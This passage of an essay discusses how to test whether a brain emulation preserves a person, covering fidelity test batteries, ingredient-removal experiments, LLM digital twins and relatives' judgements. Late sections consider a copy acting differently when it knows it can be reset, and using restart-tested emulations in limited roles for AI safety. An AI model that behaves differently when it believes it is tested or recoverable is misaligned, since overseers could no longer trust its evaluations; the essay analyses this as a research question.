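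Salamon suggested that a clan of copies from one person could take power because its members would coordinate more easily. This is most plausible soon after copying, or if the clan keeps restarting its members from the same file. But even copies with identical values can want incompatible things, because many values refer to the person who holds them. For example, two copies of a married man may each want to be the one who lives with his wife.

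## Testing whether the person was preserved

Experiments on living animals give reasons to include receptors, hormones and glia in an emulation, but they can't show how much of an individual would be lost if a copy left out any one of them. Researchers could find out by building copies with different amounts of detail and comparing each with the original. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted the field to work roughly this way. They borrowed the idea of "falsifiable design" from Nick Szabo, who argued that anyone proposing an untried technology should list its untested assumptions, along with experiments that would reduce the uncertainty.

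### A profile of test scores

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) start from the choices a modeller has to make. Halving the simulation's time step typically doubles the computation, but too long a step makes model neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Dividing each neuron into fewer compartments also reduces computation, but errors grow gradually, with no agreed point at which the model becomes inadequate. Many such choices interact, so a modeller can't tell in advance which ones matter.

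Linssen and Koene propose defining fidelity as the match between the copy's scores and the original's on a large set of tests. Modellers would then look for the design with the best match at a given cost. Some tests would compare neural activity, such as the gaps between spikes or the response to a stimulus. Others would be psychological tests of planning, memory for figures, personal memories or skill at the person's own job. The copy should match even the original's bad scores, so a dyslexic man's copy should also be dyslexic.

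The tests need to be checked for reliability and validity. A reliable test gives consistent results, which researchers can check by splitting it in half and comparing the halves. A valid test measures what it claims to measure and predicts what people do outside the laboratory. Linssen and Koene say that no standard set of tests exists, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient to show that the person was preserved. They work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which is devoted to uploading, and they assume that emulation will work.

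Keeping the scores separate matters because an average can hide a large change in one trait. Suppose two copies are scored on ten measures. One is off by 0.2 standard deviations on every measure. The other matches the original on nine but is 2 standard deviations more irritable. The average error is 0.2 for both, but only the second would alarm the family. Most of the tests that Linssen and Koene describe measure ability, so a copy could do well on them after losing much of the person's motivation.

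### Removing one ingredient at a time

Suppose researchers record 20 mice for several weeks in the same enclosure. They repeatedly measure how widely each mouse explores, how quickly it recovers from a fright and how hard it will work for sugar, to see how consistent each mouse is. They then scan one mouse and run its emulation in a virtual copy of the enclosure. If the emulation's results are closer to that mouse's than to any other's, it has passed a simple version of the roadmap's individual criterion. An emulation of a generic mouse would pass by luck about one time in 20, so the researchers would need to scan several mice.

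Next, the researchers remove an ingredient, such as neuropeptides, and run the emulation again. If they can still pick out the right mouse, that ingredient is probably unnecessary for the behaviours they measured. Nobody has an emulated mouse good enough for this experiment. It may first be possible in the worms, fish larvae and flies from which Zanichelli and colleagues hope to collect matched data. They regard mismatches between an emulation and its animal as a guide to which data to collect next.

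What counts as removing an ingredient affects what the experiment can show.

| Change to the emulated dopamine receptors | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Delete them | Whether the behaviour needs these receptors at all |
| Keep them, but hold dopamine constant | Whether the behaviour needs changes in dopamine |
| Give each cell the average number for its type | Whether this mouse's own receptor numbers matter |

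The last change is the most relevant to preserving a person's character, because a laboratory that hadn't measured someone's receptors would also have to use average ones. A mouse might be helpless without any dopamine receptors but keep its character entirely if given average ones.

Removing one ingredient at a time can also mislead if another can stand in for it, as PKCι seems to do for PKMζ in mice. Suppose researchers identify the right mouse 90% of the time with the full model, 88% without ingredient A, 87% without ingredient B and 40% without either. Testing A and B separately would suggest that neither is needed. For this reason, *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a proposal for testing AI imitations of particular people, recommends removing components in randomised combinations. Six ingredients, each present or absent, give 64 versions.

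Researchers might also retune the remaining parameters after each removal, which could hide the loss in the situations used for retuning. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) suggests fitting models of behaviour in general to one set of disturbances and testing them on another. Researchers could tune an emulated mouse on exploring and feeding, then test how it reacts to the smell of an unfamiliar predator or a night without sleep. New stresses would also be more likely to expose hidden fragility.

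### Asking people who knew the original

With a human emulation, researchers could use the personalised Turing test, in which family and friends try to tell the copy's answers from the original's. Brunet turns the result into a score. If a judge is right a fraction a of the time, then

indiscernibility = 1 − |2a − 1|.

The copy scores 1 if a judge can only guess, and 0.5 if she is right 75% of the time. It scores 0 if she is always wrong, because she can evidently tell the copy from the original and has only swapped the labels.

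The score depends on the judge as much as on the copy. A husband will notice things that a colleague misses, and ten conversations spread over six months test different things from ten thousand in a week. Brunet conjectures that short tests mainly measure style and manner, while long tests with judges who knew the person intimately would show whether the copy changes with experience as a person would. He knows of no published study in which judges interacted with an imitation of someone for weeks or months.

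A copy can easily pass a small test even if it differs noticeably from the original. Suppose a judge who correctly tells them apart 65% of the time makes 20 judgements. She would need 15 correct answers to rule out guessing at the usual 5% level, and she would get that many only about a quarter of the time.

A more basic weakness is that the test consists of conversation, and a copy that never feels hungry can still talk about food. Language models are also good at sounding human. In one test that Brunet cites, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human more than 70% of the time when it was given a persona, although the model didn't have to resemble anyone they knew.

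### Copies made without brain data

Other researchers have used language models to imitate real individuals, often calling the results digital twins. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) started much of this work. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. In the 2024 version of the study, the twins matched the participants' answers 85% as often as the participants' two sets of answers matched each other.

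In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a set of digital twins of 2,058 Americans, each built from the person's answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that these twins were 71.7% accurate on questions held back from them, about 87.7% of the accuracy people achieved on a retest.

These models had no data from a brain and needed little information about the person. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An emulation could therefore do well on a survey after losing most of what made the person distinctive, so a survey is a poor way to measure how much biological detail is necessary. A more informative test would compare the emulation with a digital twin of the same person. If the emulation did no better,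 the test would give no evidence that the brain scan had helped.

### Dividing by the person's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so an accurate copy shouldn't always give the same answer as the original either. The appropriate yardstick is

corrected agreement = (copy's agreement with the person) ÷ (person's agreement with themselves on a retest).

In a later revision of their study, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it each person's survey answers as well as the interview. The table applies the yardstick to their results. Its last column scores each method on a scale from 0% (giving everyone the most common answer) to 100% (matching people as well as they match themselves).

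| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person | Corrected agreement | Progress from the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A method that uses no information about the individual already gets 75%, so a corrected agreement of 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Someone testing an emulation should therefore report the baseline too.

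A corrected score above 100% would indicate a fault in the copy. Suppose a woman says yes to an invitation 80% of the time. Her answers on two separate occasions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and an accurate copy would agree with her equally often. A copy that always said yes would agree with her 80% of the time, for a corrected score of 80/68 ≈ 118%, because it would lack the occasional bad moods that lead her to say no.

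The person's own retest must cover the same length of time as the comparison with the copy. If researchers compare a copy with the person a year earlier, they need to know how much she would normally change in a year. Scanning would probably destroy her brain, so they would have to collect the retests beforehand. Brunet argues that checking a copy against what the original did six months later is a mistake, because the original might easily have done something else. He would instead ask whether the copy's behaviour falls within the range of what this person might do in that situation. Estimating that range takes many observations and a model of the person, and the model could be wrong.

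### Where the twins fail

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article. The researchers measured accuracy by how far a digital twin's answer was from the person's, as a fraction of the scale.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
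|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model given demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation measures whether people who scored high on a question had twins who also scored high, so it is closer to what matters for individual character. It is weak, at about 0.2. Knowing someone's answers to 500 questions barely improved accuracy over knowing only their age, sex, politics and similar facts.

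Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that twins can reproduce an experiment's average effect while giving little information about which people differ from the average. Newer models and more detailed information about each person improved some results, but not reliably. The revised study by Park and colleagues is more encouraging. Its best twins predicted scores on the main personality traits with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. Some of the difference between the studies may come from the questions, since the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring another four in ten.

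Even the best twins predicted people's choices poorly when money was at stake. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real money, in which they could share, cooperate or keep the money for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for simply predicting the average choice for everybody. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Interviews and surveys had helped a lot in predicting opinions, but they didn't help here. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and the values they express, but not how these translate into behaviour when there is something to gain.

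### Testing what somebody wants

To test whether motivation has survived, researchers would have to give the copy something to gain or lose and watch what it did.

| Test | What researchers would measure | A fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Costly choice | How much of its own money the copy gives up to keep a promise | A value that the copy professes but no longer acts on |
| Effort | When it abandons a dull task as the pay falls | Wrong dopamine or astrocyte settings |
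| Temptation | How often it breaks a resolution when a drink or a bet is available | A missing or exaggerated craving |
| Stress | Its temper and judgement after a sleepless night | Fragility that ordinary days hide |
| Long observation | Its moods and habits over months | A missing hormone cycle or a wrong learning rule |

The person would have to take each test at least twice before the scan. If a woman gave up on the dull task after 120 rounds on one day and 140 on another, a copy that gave up after 130 would be behaving like her, but one that gave up after 60 probably wouldn't be.

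It might be hard to give an emulation real stakes. Brunet conjectures that if an imitation knows its operators can undo whatever happens to it, it will not show the caution and commitment of someone who has to live with the consequences. He proposes to test this by separately varying whether the system believes it can be reset and whether the operators actually reset it. If an emulation gambles more than the original person did, its dopamine may be simulated incorrectly, or it may have realised that it can be restored from a backup.

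Linssen and Koene expect the experience of being uploaded to change a person's needs, desires and perhaps personality, whether or not the copy is accurate, so they suggest testing straight after the upload. That would miss faults that develop slowly, including those most likely to affect what the person wants. Researchers could instead run two copies of the same person in the same circumstances, one with a given biological detail and one without it. Both would experience the shock of being uploaded, so a lasting difference between them would probably come from that detail. The comparison would not reveal faults that both copies shared.

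### What relatives notice

Families of people with brain disease already have to judge whether a relative is still the same person. In 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported a survey of 248 people caring for patients with neurodegenerative disease. As Brunet summarises it, loss of moral capacities was the main reason caregivers felt the patient's identity had changed, ahead of memory loss. It was also the best predictor of damage to the relationship. In five earlier experiments, people likewise judged moral traits more essential to identity than memories.

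This fits poorly with the roadmap's emphasis on memories and skills. If relatives' judgement is the standard, a copy that forgets most of the 1990s but is as kind and honest as ever may do better than one with perfect recall that no longer cares about other people. Tests of generosity, honesty and loyalty would then deserve considerable weight.

The survey has limits as a guide to emulation. Caregivers were describing people they had to look after, and cruelty or indifference hurts a carer more directly than forgetfulness does. They also saw large losses, whereas a copying error might make someone only slightly colder. Relatives can also miss private motives. A man's wife may know how he treats waiters but not how much he wants to leave his job. If she knew he was a copy, she might also blame every ordinary change on a copying error, so researchers would need to ask her the same questions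 about him before the scan.

Brunet suggests asking whether close relatives would first notice that the copy's values or manner had shifted, or that it had stopped changing as people do, for example that it never held a grudge or grew tired of anything. The answer would help modellers decide whether to spend more effort on measuring a person's traits or on correctly modelling the rules by which the person changes.

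### What the copy is for

How closely an emulation must match the original person to pass a test depends on its purpose. A laboratory studying how a drug affects appetite needs an emulation whose hunger works like a human's, but it doesn't need any particular person's memories or sense of humour.

No agreed test exists for whether an emulation preserves a person, and almost everything about the original matters to someone hoping to survive death. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* asked people in that field whether an emulation could be genuine revival. Respondents might reasonably attach conditions about accuracy or the type of computer, and some supporters of emulation think that any copy at once becomes a distinct person, whose deletion would be a death. Asking the copy would not help because, as one respondent pointed out, a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic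 about surviving by emulation would still be enthusiastic about it.

Using copies of trusted people to work on AI safety, as Salamon and Carl Shulman discussed, sets a different standard. Salamon argued that human emulations would be relatively predictable because they would share human values, while a newly designed AI might have almost any values. If a country was four years ahead in an arms race and could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 years to work on safety. She added that operators could test a copy repeatedly, restarting it from the beginning each time, and then give it a carefully limited role, though moral objections might prevent this.

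Such a copy could lose its taste in music without much harm, but it would have to stay honest under pressure and with far more power than the original ever had. Showing this would take many tests. Even if a copy resisted temptation in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a thousand copies each facing a similar temptation once a day would fail about ten times a day. The copies would also share any fault in the scan, so many might fail at the same time.

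A writer on an online forum argued in 2026 that research on emulation would do harm well before it produced a trustworthy person. The writer expected researchers to master different parts of the brain at different times, so accurate models of how neurons learn could exist long before a whole human emulation. AI developers could use these partial emulations to build more capable systems that lacked the rest of human nature. Filling the gaps with machine learning would make matters worse, because training a system to be useful is easier than training it to be human. An emulation completed this way might be just like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge.

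The author admits not being an expert in neuroscience, thinks few ideas have passed from brain research to AI so far, and allows that mapping connections without working out the brain's learning rules might be harmless. Salamon had a similar worry that better hardware, imaging and neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation, and she was unsure which would gain more. Ingredient-removal experiments could increase this danger by showing which parts of a brain a capable mind can do without, and some of those might be the parts that make it care about anyone. A human emulation is also probably decades away, so trusted copies may come too late to help with AI safety.

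### When a copy fails

An emulation that fails a test may suffer. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could be predisposed to mental illness, or develop disorders that don't exist in nature. Finding the necessary level of detail involves making such emulations on purpose. Running 64 versions of each of 20 mice for a month would be about 105 years of mouse life, much of it in damaged brains. If an emulation lacked something that normally helps fear fade, the mouse might be terrified for the whole run. If the fault also affected movement, the mouse might not show its fear.

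Researchers could start with small pieces of tissue, move on to the simplest animals that can answer the question, and stop a run if the activity looked like pain or prolonged fear. These precautions don't settle whether an emulated mouse can suffer, and Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement about which mental capacities give an upload moral status. The tests most relevant to motivation, which involve stress and temptation, are also the most likely to be unpleasant.

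Human copies would raise harder problems. The person being scanned can consent to the tests, but the copy will undergo them, and it may want to refuse what it remembers agreeing to. Linssen and Koene suppose that an emulated person who was suffering could ask the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, but operators might have different rules about granting such requests. Linssen and Koene also want clear liability for defects that arise during the upload or from running someone at too low a fidelity for a long time. Brunet wants researchers to decide on the moral status of short-lived imitations before creating any that have something to lose.

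A copy that scored too low to count as the original person could still have his memories, love his children and want to go on living. Deleting it and trying again with better parameters might amount to killing someone, so a laboratory would have to decide before the first run what to do with such a copy.
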